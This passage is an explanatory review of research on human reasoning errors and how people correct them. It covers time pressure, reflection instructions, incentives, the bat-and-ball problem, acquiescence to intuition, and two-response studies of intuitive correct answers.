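| Moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

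The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. Time pressure can make everyone play worse without changing how they rank, so a stable ranking doesn't show that it is harmless. Earlier research had seemed to show that it was, because players' results in blitz tournaments closely matched their ratings from slower games.

A second study covered 11 world championship matches between seven players, all of whom held the title at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. They spent more than 6 minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than 2 minutes on moves 36 to 40, when time was running out. Losses per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. After move 40, the players received more time, slowed down and lost less per move.

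Yet for most of the game, moves made in under a minute lost less on average than slower ones, presumably because the champions moved quickly when the right move was clear. In moves 36 to 40, however, the average loss on fast moves rose sharply. Fast moves also lost more when a player had 5 minutes or less before the time limit, so choosing to move quickly is very different from being forced to by the clock.

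The championship records cannot prove that lack of time caused the errors. A player may be short of time because the position is difficult, and players also make more errors in difficult positions. Players can think during their opponent's turn, so some moves that look instant may have followed long deliberation. The comparison between standard and blitz games is stronger evidence because the same people played the same opponents under both time limits.

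Skilled players seem to have better intuitions, but they also know when to distrust them. Vidulich and Tsang describe a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for up to 5 minutes about each position. In 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones, the stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned, and their final choices were better than the moves they mentioned first.

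This is evidence against the idea that expertise makes deliberation unnecessary. It is less relevant to statistical rules, because a chess player uses the extra time mostly to work out the consequences of a particular move, not to remember a general principle. A statistics expert who thinks of the conjunction rule needs only a moment to apply it to the Linda problem.

### Waiting, reflecting and explaining

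Many experiments compare hurried people only with people told to take their time. If the hurried group is less accurate, the difference could come entirely from the harm done by hurrying, so it doesn't show that telling people to slow down helps. To test that, researchers need a third group that works at its own pace.

Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) included such groups in an online experiment with 1,748 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*. Everyone answered four trick questions that need almost no arithmetic. One asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Many people think of first, but the answer is second.

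One group saw a timer and a request to think carefully for at least 20 seconds before each answer. Another wrote at least one sentence to justify each answer. Both groups and one of the control groups had first written four sentences describing an object, so that exercise could not explain any difference between them.

Asking people to wait made no detectable difference. Their scores differed from the control group's by 0.03 standard deviations, whereas people who justified their answers scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than the control group. Recalling a time when careful reasoning had turned out well did not help either, and 21% of the people given that task dropped out of the study.

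The timer was a weak test of waiting because people could answer before the 20 seconds were up, and 45% did so at least once. The control group also took about 19 seconds per question, compared with about 23 seconds in the group asked to wait. People who always waited scored 2.70 out of 4 on average, while the others scored 2.02, but careful people may be more likely both to wait as instructed and to read the questions properly. An enforced delay might work better, and Isler and colleagues recommend testing one.

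People who had to justify their answers spent about 63 seconds per question, including writing time. Explaining why overtaking the second runner puts you first is difficult, so the attempt may reveal the mistake, or it may just make people read the question again. These puzzles depend more on careful reading than on learned rules, so the gain shows that checking can help people who already have what they need to answer correctly. It doesn't show whether justification would also bring the conjunction rule to mind.

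Results from other tasks are mixed. Several studies found that justification reduces framing effects, in which people's choices change with how the same outcomes are described. Isler and colleagues also cite evidence that justification can make decisions worse, especially when people want to reach a particular conclusion and use the explanation to defend it.

An instruction can also require reasoning that some people find hard. Thompson cites a 2010 study by Evans and colleagues in which telling people to reason logically improved accuracy, but only among those with high cognitive capacity. The others may have tried just as hard but been unable to keep the premises in mind and work through them. Ignoring a belief takes effort too. People normally have more attention left for a memory task when they reason about familiar material than when they reason about neutral material, but they have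 less left if they have to ignore what they believe.

### Hard-to-read fonts

A less direct way to encourage deliberation is to make a problem hard to read. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half in a clear font and half in a small, faint one. With the clear font, 90% of students made at least one mistake, compared with 35% with the faint font. The researchers suggested that students took the difficulty of reading as a sign that the problem was hard, and so trusted their first answer less.

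In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on the proportion of correct answers. They also found no benefit at particular levels of cognitive ability or in particular experimental settings. The fonts slowed people down slightly, but the extra time did not help them.

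The pooled data deserve much more weight than the single experiment, which had only 20 students in each group. They count against the idea that hard-to-read text is enough to prompt useful deliberation. They don't refute the evidence that people reconsider answers that come to mind slowly, because a faint font makes the question harder to read but doesn't necessarily make the tempting answer harder to think of. Once someone has read the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents may come to mind as easily as it would in a clear font.

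### A month's income for the right answer

People might make fewer errors if the answers mattered more to them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for unusually large rewards. Students first answered two questions for a fixed payment, then two questions of a different kind with a chance to win either about $1.30 or about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

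Some students answered the bat-and-ball problem and a similar puzzle about nurses. Others worked on Wason's four-card problem, either with colours and numbers or in a version about the legal drinking age. A third type of question concerned base rates. In one, 10 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. The test is positive for 8 of these 10, but also for 95 of the 990 women without cancer, so only 8 of the 103 women who test positive (about 8%) have cancer. Students saw such problems either as counts of people with a diagram or as percentages.

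The larger reward increased the time students spent on a question by 39% on average. The table shows the proportion of correct answers, counting a base-rate answer as correct if it was within 5 percentage points of the right one.

| Problem | Chance to win $1.30 | Chance to win $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, nurses | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates as counts of people | 25% | 33% |
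| Four cards, colours and numbers | 19% | 14% |
| Four cards, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. The students also made some numerical estimates after seeing an irrelevant number, and the larger reward did not reduce that number's influence. Most of the 68 forecasters, mainly economists, expected larger effects. On average they predicted performance would improve by about a quarter when a small reward replaced the fixed payment, and by another quarter when the large reward replaced the small one.

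The evidence that money makes no difference is stronger for some problems than for others. The results rule out a gain of more than about 4 percentage points for base rates given as percentages, and more than 3 for the cards with colours and numbers. Gains of up to 18 points remain possible for base rates given as counts of people, and up to 14 for the cards about drinking.

Enke and colleagues suggest that higher rewards make people rely less on their first answer, but this helps only when people can find a better one. Students who doubt that the ball costs 10 cents already know the arithmetic needed to correct the mistake. In the cancer problem, they also have to see that they should compare the 8 women with everyone who tested positive, and thinking for longer about the wrong comparison will not show them that.

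Another possibility is that even with a reward of a month's income, students did not doubt their answers much. Students' average confidence in their answers to the bat-and-ball and nurses problems was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 39% of the answers were correct. Confidence hardly differed between the smaller and larger rewards. Someone who feels sure of an answer may spend the extra time rereading the question without seriously looking for an alternative.

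### Slowing down compared with knowing the rule

These explanations depend on whether people know the relevant rule. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, first measured whether people knew the rules, then changed how they approached the problems. They analyzed data from 1,706 people in the United States, who took part online in two sessions at least a day apart.

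In the first session, people answered two simple questions about each of six rules. In one question testing the conjunction rule, they read that Sally owns a car and ranked three statements: that it has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that it has Bluetooth speakers and is green. Nothing about Sally makes the combination tempting, so people who ranked it last showed at least some grasp of the rule.

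The second session contained two harder problems for each rule, including the Linda problem. One group received ordinary instructions to give their best answer, and another had to give the first answer that came to mind. A third had to reflect deeply before each answer, and a fourth could win 50 cents for a correct answer to a randomly chosen question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

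| Problem | First answer | Ordinary instructions | Reflect deeply | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, such as Linda | 35% | 39% | 42% | 42% |
| Repeated predictions | 30% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Risk of acting or not acting | 72% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| Base rates | 63% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| Trays of marbles | 55% | 69% | 71% | 70% |
| Evidence needed for a comparison | 59% | 67% | 69% | 64% |
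| Average | 52% | 59% | 62% | 60% |

Time pressure lowered average accuracy by 6.7 percentage points compared with ordinary instructions, while asking people to reflect raised it by only 2.7. People did take longer when asked to reflect, so the instruction changed their behaviour. But once Lawson and colleagues accounted for how well people knew the rules, the gain was no longer distinguishable from chance, partly because the group asked to reflect happened to know the rules slightly better.

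The effects varied by problem. Hurrying did the most harm when people chose between trays with 1 winning marble out of 10, 2 out of 25 or 4 out of 50. They had to work out and compare chances of 10% and 8%, which is easy but takes a moment. Hurrying made almost no difference when people chose between a 10% risk of dying from flu and a 5% risk of dying from the vaccine, perhaps because comparing the two risks takes no calculation.

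In the prediction problem, 7 of 10 cards have a 1 on the hidden side and 3 have a 2. People guess the top card after each of ten shuffles. Always guessing 1 is right 7 times out of 10 on average, whereas guessing 1 seven times and 2 three times is right only 5.8 times (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3). Most people did not guess 1 every time, even when asked to reflect, although reflecting takes little effort and the calculation is short. They may have thought carefully about how to make their guesses match the proportions of 1s and 2s in the deck.

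Knowing the rule was linked to much larger differences in accuracy. Among people given ordinary instructions, those who got both simple questions about a rule right solved 68.5% of the harder problems that required it, compared with 26.5% for those who got both wrong.

Part of that difference reflects general ability or care, because people who know one statistical rule tend to know others. When Lawson and colleagues compared performance on each problem with knowledge of rules that did *not* apply to it, the difference was still 30.7 points. But when they included several kinds of knowledge and ability in the same analysis, knowing the relevant rule predicted success much better than knowing a randomly chosen one. Each additional correct answer about the relevant rule multiplied the odds of solving the harder problem by about 1.8. The request to reflect multiplied them by about 1.1 compared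 with ordinary instructions, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

Knowing the rule mattered more than being asked to reflect, even on base-rate problems, where slowing down seemed most useful. In one, 10% of a group are engineers and 90% are lawyers, and a description of a man called Sam gives almost no information about his profession. People estimated how likely he was to be an engineer. Each additional correct answer to the simple questions about base rates went with an estimate about 22 percentage points lower, and so usually closer to 10%. The request to reflect lowered the estimate by less than 4 points. In a similar problem about students, the figures were 14 points and less than 1 point.

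The comparison somewhat favors knowing a rule over slowing down, because Lawson and colleagues randomly assigned only the instructions. The instructions must therefore have caused any real difference between the groups that received different ones. But the study did not teach anyone a rule, and people who already knew one may have differed in ways it did not measure. The results show who solved the problems, but not how much teaching the rule would help those who did not.

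Another group answered each problem twice, as in the two-response procedure but without a strict deadline. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, almost exactly the level that people with ordinary instructions reached with a single answer. The second answer therefore seems to have only restored the accuracy lost by hurrying the first. A large improvement between two answers need not mean that people would benefit from reflecting more than they usually do.

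Lawson and colleagues found no sign that a request to reflect helped people who knew the rule more than anyone else, although the accessibility account might lead one to expect it. They did find weak evidence that hurrying did more harm to those people, who had more to lose from it. When working at their own pace, people who knew the rule may already have taken as much time as they could use, and even deep reflection may not bring a known rule to mind.

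## Why a noticed error is often left standing or only partly corrected

Someone who doubts their first answer may override it, adjust it only partly, find reasons to keep it, or keep it even though they recognise that it is probably wrong. Researchers can study these responses directly by telling people that their first answer is wrong and recording what they do next.

In a 2023 paper in the journal *Cognition*, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick report 59 studies with 72,310 participants, most of them on the bat-and-ball problem.

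### Telling people that 10 cents is wrong

In 2005, Frederick wrote that catching the error is "tantamount to solving the problem". *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* quotes this remark and objects that people also need the numerical ability to find the right answer.

Meyer and Frederick's later results count against the remark. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, describes increasingly direct hints. The mildest were warnings such as "Be careful! Many people miss this problem", which raised accuracy from 13% to 23%. A stronger hint said that the answer was not 10 cents. Some people saw it from the start, and others saw it after answering and could then revise their answer. Two further versions used prices of $110 and $100. One asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5,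 and the other told them that it was $5 and asked them to enter it.

| What people read | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of four warnings, or none | 3,219 | Between 9 points less accurate and 17 points more accurate with a warning |
| "10 cents is not the answer", from the start or after a first answer | 7,766 | 16 to 23 points more accurate with the hint |
| Consider whether the answer could be $5 | 2,002 | 31% correct, more than double the usual rate |
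| The answer is $5; enter 5 | 1,001 | 77% correct |

Many people still failed to solve the bat-and-ball problem after reading that 10 cents was wrong, and in some of the experiments most people failed. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that almost half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents.

Meyer and Frederick use the hint to divide people into three groups. The reflective solve the problem on the first attempt. The "careless" answer 10 cents but change to 5 when they learn that this is wrong, so they could have solved the problem without the hint. The "hopeless" do not reach the right answer even after the hint, because they are unable or unwilling to work it out.

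Weak algebra cannot fully explain the hopeless group. People who consider $5 can check it without an equation, by seeing that a $5 ball and a $105 bat cost $110 together and differ by $100. Yet 69% of the people asked to consider $5 still got the problem wrong.

Some participants may not have been trying. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) suggests that a few were joking and that a version with payment for correct answers would have been useful, although it says joking probably doesn't explain the results. In the last row of the table, 23% of people didn't enter an answer that was in front of them. If roughly the same share of those asked to consider $5 paid no attention, about 46% could probably have entered a 5 but didn't. Payment would probably help somewhat, as it did among the students in Nairobi.

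Meyer and Frederick also confronted people with the arithmetic. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1.00, the difference is 90 cents. Many people kept their answer anyway, and some reported that $1.00 and $0.10 differ by $1.00. Meyer and Frederick don't think anyone really believes this. They compare it to the defences people offer for wrong choices in Wason's four-card problem, and to the way a method that has just worked can keep people from noticing what is different about the next problem.

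### Checks that let a near miss through

People may also check their answer and wrongly conclude that it is right. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people check only roughly, so they accept an answer that is nearly right.

The tempting answer implies prices that differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the bat instead cost 60 cents more than the ball, subtraction would give 50 cents for the ball and leave 60 cents for the bat. These prices differ by only 10 cents, so even a rough check should show that something is wrong. (The correct price of the ball is then 25 cents.)

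When Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference, people slowed down and accuracy rose from 14% to 57%, even though the algebra was no easier. But the smaller differences may also have made the wrong answer less tempting in the first place. Kahneman thinks 10 cents comes to mind partly because $1.10 splits so naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and $1.10 doesn't split as naturally into 60 and 50 cents. People could have answered more slowly because they questioned the tempting answer more often or because it tempted them less.

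If rough checking is the right explanation, telling people to check their work will help least with answers that are only slightly wrong.

### Why adjustments fall short

Many judgments, such as how bad an experience was or how much to pay for a public good, have no single correct answer to check against. When people adjust such a judgment, their first impression acts as what Kahneman calls an anchor, a starting value they don't move far enough from. De Neys's model suggests one reason they stop early. If deliberation ends as soon as uncertainty falls below a threshold, a small change may be enough to make an answer feel acceptable.

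Kahneman's main examples are judgments in which people neglect quantity. In a 1993 study by Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much their households would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundred times as many birds raised the amount by only 10%. According to Kahneman, people put a value on a typical bird in trouble and ignore how many there are, although almost everyone would agree that saving more birds is worth more.

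He lists three conditions for quantity to affect a judgment. People must know the quantity, be reminded that it matters, and be able to notice that their first impression ignores it. Experiments in which each person judges many combinations, such as loud and quiet noises of different durations, meet all three conditions. People in these experiments do take quantity into account, but they add a small, roughly constant amount for it, whereas the rule calls for something closer to multiplication.

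Suppose a loud noise causes 4 units of discomfort per second and a quieter one causes 2. The table compares the total discomfort with the judgments of someone who starts from an impression of each noise and adds 5 points when the noise lasts twice as long.

| | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Loud noise, multiplying | 40 | 80 |
| Quiet noise, multiplying | 20 | 40 |
| Loud noise, adding | 40 | 45 |
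| Quiet noise, adding | 20 | 25 |

The gap between the two noises grows from 20 to 40 as the noises get longer if people multiply, but stays at 20 if they add. Kahneman reports the additive pattern in four sets of experiments, on unpleasant sounds, painful pressure, payments to restore damaged populations of popular and less popular species, and predictions about people from a description and a base rate. The pattern appeared for sounds even though the researchers had selected participants especially sensitive to duration.

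A constant gap does not prove that people adjust from an anchor. If someone's ratings rise with the logarithm of discomfort, so that large amounts get squeezed together on the scale, correct multiplication will also produce a constant gap, because

log(intensity × duration) = log(intensity) + log(duration)

Payments in dollars are less open to this objection, although a household's budget also limits how fast its offers can grow. The objection doesn't affect the result for birds, because an increase from $78 to $88 is tiny on any reasonable scale. That result is better evidence that people neglect quantity than that they adjust for it.

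### Thinking hard in defence of the first answer

Deliberation can also leave the first answer unchanged. Pennycook and colleagues distinguish two forms of deliberation that can follow once a person detects a conflict. In *rationalization*, people look for reasons to support the first answer and don't seriously consider the other. In *decoupling*, the thinking behind an override, they hold back the first answer and consider alternatives. They may then choose a competing intuition or construct a new answer from several intuitions.

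The two are hard to tell apart because both take time. Pennycook and colleagues therefore shortened the base-rate problem to two groups, their sizes and a single trait, such as "kind" for someone who is either a nanny or a politician. In the first experiment, 62 students answered 132 of these problems. In half of them, the trait pointed to the smaller group, and students chose the larger group only 44% of the time, compared with 97% when the trait also pointed to the larger group. A second experiment compared extreme base rates, such as 995 to 5, with more moderate ones. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

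| | No conflict | Conflict, answer follows the trait | Conflict, answer follows the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, extreme base rates | 696 | 1,095 | 1,258 |
| Second experiment, extreme base rates | 787 | 1,385 | 1,504 |
| Second experiment, moderate base rates | 778 | 898 | 1,470 |

The second experiment gives the better evidence that noticing a conflict and overriding the intuitive answer are separate processes. People who followed the trait took about 600 milliseconds longer than on problems without a conflict when base rates were extreme, but only 120 milliseconds longer when they were moderate. Answers that followed the base rate took about 700 milliseconds longer in both cases. Moderate base rates seem to have made the conflict harder to notice without making the override any quicker.

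People who followed the trait may have spent their extra time rationalizing, but this is less certain. Response times cannot show what people were thinking, and half a second is enough time to hesitate but not to build much of an argument. Research on Wason's four-card problem gives more direct evidence of rationalizing. Pennycook and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people spent much of their time looking at the cards they went on to choose, as they would if they were justifying those choices rather than testing the alternatives.

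In the first experiment, people who chose the base rate more often also needed less extra time to choose it. They may have been better at holding back their first answer, or better at using base rates. The psychologist Jonathan Evans suggested a simpler possibility to Pennycook, that some people initially preferred base rates and others preferred descriptions, and everyone was quicker to give the kind of answer they preferred.

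### Keeping an answer one knows is wrong

Some people keep their first answer without being convinced by it, unlike those who rationalize and end up believing it. The psychologist Jane Risen calls this acquiescence. For example, students at the University of Chicago avoid stepping on a seal in the floor of a campus building although they know it won't affect whether they graduate, according to an article on Risen's work in The Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper.

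Risen (2015), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, points out that even intelligent, educated and emotionally stable adults are superstitious. Kahneman and Frederick's model can explain why a superstitious thought comes to mind and why people often fail to question it. It has more trouble explaining why some people decide the thought is irrational and act on it anyway. Risen and Nussbaum (2015), in a newspaper summary of the argument, *Believing What You Don't Believe*, conclude that people who detect an error don't necessarily correct it. This acquiescence resembles what Stanovich calls override failure, but requires that the person explicitly acknowledge the mistake.

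Superstitions are difficult to use as evidence because following them usually has no real downside. A student who walks around the seal loses a second or two and avoids a small worry. Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, therefore looked for choices in which people have a mistaken intuition, recognise that it is irrational, and follow it even when doing so leaves them worse off. They asked participants separately which option felt right intuitively, which was rational, and which they wanted to choose.

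In the first study, 201 people chose between two trays of marbles for a chance to win $3. One tray had 10 winning marbles out of 100, a 10% chance, and the other had 1 out of 9, an 11% chance. In a control version, the worse tray had 1 winning marble out of 10, so it no longer had more winners than the better tray. Among the 190 people who said the better tray was the rational choice, choices did not differ significantly between the two versions. Walco and Risen treat this study as only suggestive. The better tray was also worth just 3 cents more on average, so people had little to lose by following a feeling.

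In the second study, the wrong choice cost more money. Participants guessed which of three envelopes contained $5, wrote their name on it, and could then exchange it for both others. Keeping the envelope gave them a one in three chance of winning, worth $1.67 on average, while exchanging it gave them a two in three chance, worth $3.33. In the control version, people chose between one randomly selected envelope and the other two. Of the 150 participants, 118 recognised that two envelopes were better than one. Even among these, people who had picked and signed an envelope were more likely than those in the control version to settle for one.

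A third study, with 197 people, used the card game blackjack, in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Players holding 13 against a dealer's 4 tend to feel they should take another card, although they are more likely to win if they don't. Walco and Risen compared this hand with one where the better choice improved the chance of winning by as much but matched most players' intuition. People who could identify the better choice for both hands were still much more likely to make the worse one when their intuition favoured it.

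The version of the research published in 2017 added a study of American football. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, participants imagined coaching a team that was narrowly ahead and had to decide whether to kick the ball away or try to keep it. They read that trying to keep it gave the better chance of winning. Of the 205 people who faced this choice, 81 felt that kicking was better but acknowledged that trying to keep the ball gave better odds. More than half of the 81 chose to kick. Across the four studies, between 30% and just over 50% of the people with a mistaken intuition went along with it.

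Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021), in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, report acquiescence in four further studies that varied base rates and ratios. How often it occurred depended on the task and on people's Cognitive Reflection Test scores.

These studies show convincingly that people can name the better option and then choose the other one. It is harder to establish whether they believe what they say. When asked what "reason" favours, people may report what they think a statistician would say without accepting it themselves. They may also care about more than winning. Someone who gives up the envelope with the $5 in it may regret this more than someone who never had it, and could decide that avoiding the regret is worth $1.67. If so, the choice is not clearly a mistake, though it still goes against what the person says is the best way to win.

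Acquiescence can also turn into rationalization. Walco suggests that people acquiesce more readily when they can tell themselves that a general truth doesn't apply to their case. A football coach may accept that keeping the ball is usually right but think that this game is different. If the coach comes to believe that kicking gives the better chance here, this is no longer acquiescence, because the coach no longer sees kicking as an error.

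### When the rule itself leads people astray

Besides trusting a mistaken intuition, people can make mistakes by carefully following a rule where it doesn't apply, as some do with a statistical rule they have just learned.

Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton made this argument in 1999 about sunk costs, which are money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. Whether to continue a project should depend only on its future costs and benefits. Yet people sit through dull films because they have paid for the ticket, and Britain and France kept developing the supersonic airliner Concorde long after it was clear that it would lose money. Arkes and Ayton attribute this behavior to adults applying the rule "don't waste" too broadly. The rule helps when it stops people from throwing away something useful, but it misleads them when the money is gone whatever they do, because finishing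 a bad project wastes more.

If a learned rule causes the error, people who haven't learned the rule should make the error less often. Conversable Economist's *Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2014) summarises the evidence that Arkes and Ayton collected. In a 1997 study, children imagined going to a fairground with a 50 pence coin and a one pound coin. They planned to spend the 50 pence on a ride but lost either the coin or the ticket they had bought with it. Either way they had lost 50 pence, and the ride would cost another 50. Most of the older children would still pay for the ride if they had lost the coin but not if they had lost the ticket. The youngest, aged 5 and 6, generally wanted to buy a ticket in both cases.

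The other comparison was with animals. Researchers exposed mother mice to an intruder and measured how fiercely they defended their young. Some mothers had four pups throughout, while others had raised eight but had only four left when the intruder arrived. The two groups defended their litters equally, although the second had invested twice as much. Mothers that still had eight pups were more aggressive.

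Conversable Economist doubts, with good reason, that such studies show that children and animals ignore sunk costs. The fairground question isn't about persisting with a bad investment, and the older children may have been following a different rule, against paying twice for the same ride. The mice faced a threat to their young and may have responded only to how many pups were there. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues argued that mice and rats are sensitive to sunk costs. It is plausible that adults take a rule against waste too far, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

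Another study that Arkes and Ayton discuss makes a better case that deliberate strategies can do harm. People aged 3 to 18 pressed one of three knobs on each of 80 trials to win marbles. Only one knob ever gave marbles, on 33% of presses for some people and 66% for others. The best strategy is to keep pressing that knob, and the youngest children were the most likely to do so. Older participants tried complicated sequences, apparently because they thought some pattern would win every time. At the 66% rate, pressing the right knob every time wins on 66% of trials, while pressing it two-thirds of the time wins on only 44%. Most of the adults in Lawson and colleagues' card-guessing problem did not keep guessing the more common number, and they may have made a similar mistake.

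### Which changes count as corrections

The experiments with hints show how people can change to the right answer without applying the rule. Most of those who entered 5 after reading "The answer is $5" may have learned nothing about the price of the ball. A follow-up question would help distinguish them from people who understood. If a bat and a ball cost $220 together and the bat costs $200 more than the ball, someone who understands the relation will say the ball costs $10. Someone who is copying may say $5 again, and someone who has gone back to subtracting will say $20.

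A change can also bring an answer closer to the truth while introducing a new error. With a description 20 times as common among the French as among Americans, the person in the survey problem had about a 91% chance of being American. Someone who first says 10%, then remembers the base rate and says 99.5%, has moved much closer to the right figure. But they are now ignoring the description instead of the base rate, since 99.5% would be correct only if the description carried no information. If the question offers only the options "American" and "French", the researcher will record a simple correction.

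Acquiescence is another possible reason for giving the same wrong answer twice. Someone who answers "doctor" both times may have decided that "nurse" was more likely but been unable to choose it. Researchers can identify such people by asking separately about intuition, reason and choice, as Walco and Risen did. For judgments on a scale, such as the odds that Tom W. studies computer science, researchers can compare how far an answer moves with how far the rule requires it to move.

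## Correct answers that arrive without deliberation

People can correct their first answer only if it was wrong. The default-interventionist view assumes that first answers to conflict problems are nearly always wrong, and researchers can test this assumption with the two-response procedure.

### What people answered first

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with 419 people in the United States and Canada. Each person answered eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms, and half of each kind were conflict problems. In the first experiment, people had to give the first answer that came to mind. The second added a three-second limit, the third added a pattern of dots to remember, and the fourth added both. The table shows how often each pattern of answers occurred on the conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments.

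| First answer, final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common pattern was for both the first and final answers to be wrong, as the default-interventionist view predicts. But 74.8% of the correct final answers on base-rate problems, and 87.6% on syllogisms, had been correct from the start.

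Deliberation sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. People corrected about 15% of their wrong first answers to base-rate problems and 11% of those to syllogisms. But they also changed 10% and 8% of their correct first answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 33% to 40% on base-rate problems and from 46% to 48% on syllogisms. In both tasks, people were about 15 points less confident in first answers they later changed, and they took longer over the second answer.

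### Guessing and quick deliberation

With only two options, a person who guesses at random will be right half the time. On the no-conflict problems, people's first answers were right 92% of the time for base rates and 77% for syllogisms. If every mistake was an unlucky guess, there were about as many lucky guesses. The same rate of guessing on the conflict problems would produce correct first answers 8% of the time for base rates and 23% for syllogisms. Guessing could then explain about a quarter of the correct first answers to base-rate problems and half of those to syllogisms.

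Bago and De Neys reply that guessing should not produce consistent answers across problems. On base-rate problems, 60% of participants showed the same pattern of answers on every conflict problem. Only 35% did so on syllogisms, where guessing is the more serious concern, so the reply is weaker there.

The deadline and the memory task did not make correct first answers rarer, as they should have if some people were reaching those answers by deliberating very quickly. People were right both times on 27% of base-rate trials with instructions alone and 33% with both constraints. For syllogisms, the figures were 35% and 50%. The researchers discarded 16.7% of the trials in the experiment with both constraints because people answered too late or forgot the dots, and those trials may have come from people who were struggling. But counting every discarded trial as wrong would still leave the figures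 at about 27% and 41%, no lower than with instructions alone.

The tempting answer seems to have also occurred to people who got the problem right. Those who were right both times were 5 to 7 points less confident in their first answer than people who correctly solved the no-conflict problems. Among people who were wrong both times, the difference was about 6 points on base-rate problems and too small to distinguish from chance on syllogisms.

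Participants chose between two printed answers rather than producing their own. Bago and De Neys think this makes the task a fairer test of intuition, since typing out a conclusion may take controlled effort. They compare a fast correct answer to recognising a name on a list, and a deliberate one to recalling the name unaided. On this view, a person may sense that "boxer" is a doubtful answer but need to deliberate to explain why. The experiments therefore show that many people can quickly pick the answer a rule gives, but not that they can quickly work through the rule.

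### How a rule could become automatic

De Neys attributes these fast correct answers to practice. Children have to work out slowly which of two fractions is larger, but after years of schoolwork the answer can come to mind without effort. Researchers already agree that many tempting answers become automatic through learning, and De Neys proposes that the rule's answer can too.

Most researchers had assumed that people with greater cognitive ability do better on conflict problems because they are better at correcting their first answers. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) proposed instead that their first answers may be different. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) compared the two explanations in two studies that used the two-response procedure, and found that ability predicted correct first answers better than it predicted successful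 corrections.

More able people may have learned the rules earlier and practised them more, which would fit De Neys's account. Alternatively, they may think faster and so still manage to deliberate despite the deadline and the memory task. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

If practice makes a rule automatic, correct first answers should become more common with age. Raoelison, Boissin and colleagues (2021) set out to test this in *From slow to fast logic* by comparing 7th-grade and 12th-grade pupils. *Emergence of the smart intuitor*, a later study by Laura Charbit and colleagues, compared the same two grades and also measured cognitive ability. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, reports that more than 300 French pupils took part, about half around age 12 and the rest around 17. They answered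 base-rate problems in the two-response procedure, with a three-second limit and a memory task for the first answer.

The 17-year-olds gave more correct first answers than the 12-year-olds, and only the 17-year-olds improved when they had time to think. Among the 17-year-olds, those with higher ability were the most likely to correct a wrong first answer, but unlike in adults, ability was not strongly linked to getting the first answer right. Among the 12-year-olds, ability predicted neither getting the first answer right nor correcting a wrong one.

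These results suggest three stages. The youngest pupils do not use the base rates however long they have, older pupils use them mainly after thinking, and able adults often use them at once. These stages resemble Stanovich's scale, which runs from not knowing a rule to applying it automatically. However, no one followed the same pupils as they grew up, and 17-year-olds differ from 12-year-olds in working memory and reading speed as well as in how much practice they have had. The pupils also tried the bat-and-ball problem, but too few solved it for the researchers to analyse the results, so the evidence for these stages comes from one kind of problem.

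A more direct test is whether people's first answers improve with practice. *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) used a short training session on bat-and-ball problems.

According to *Rethinking fast and slow*, good reasoners stand out mainly because their first intuitions are right, not because they correct wrong ones. This fits most of the correct answers in Bago and De Neys's experiments, but a quarter of the correct answers to base-rate problems came from people who had changed their minds.

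### Does each answer belong to one kind of thinking?

De Neys uses these findings to argue against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that one answer to a problem can come only from intuition and the other only from deliberation. The assumption concerns conflict problems, where intuition supposedly cannot produce the answer that follows from the rule. Nobody assumes this about easy questions, such as whether 9 is more than 1.

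He finds the same assumption in research on moral judgment. Many psychologists have treated refusal to kill one person to save five as intuitive, and willingness to do so as the result of deliberation. But in two-response studies, people who accept the killing after deliberating have usually accepted it in their first answer too. Similarly, a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on sharing money found that limiting deliberation raised the rate of generous choices by an average of only 3.1%.

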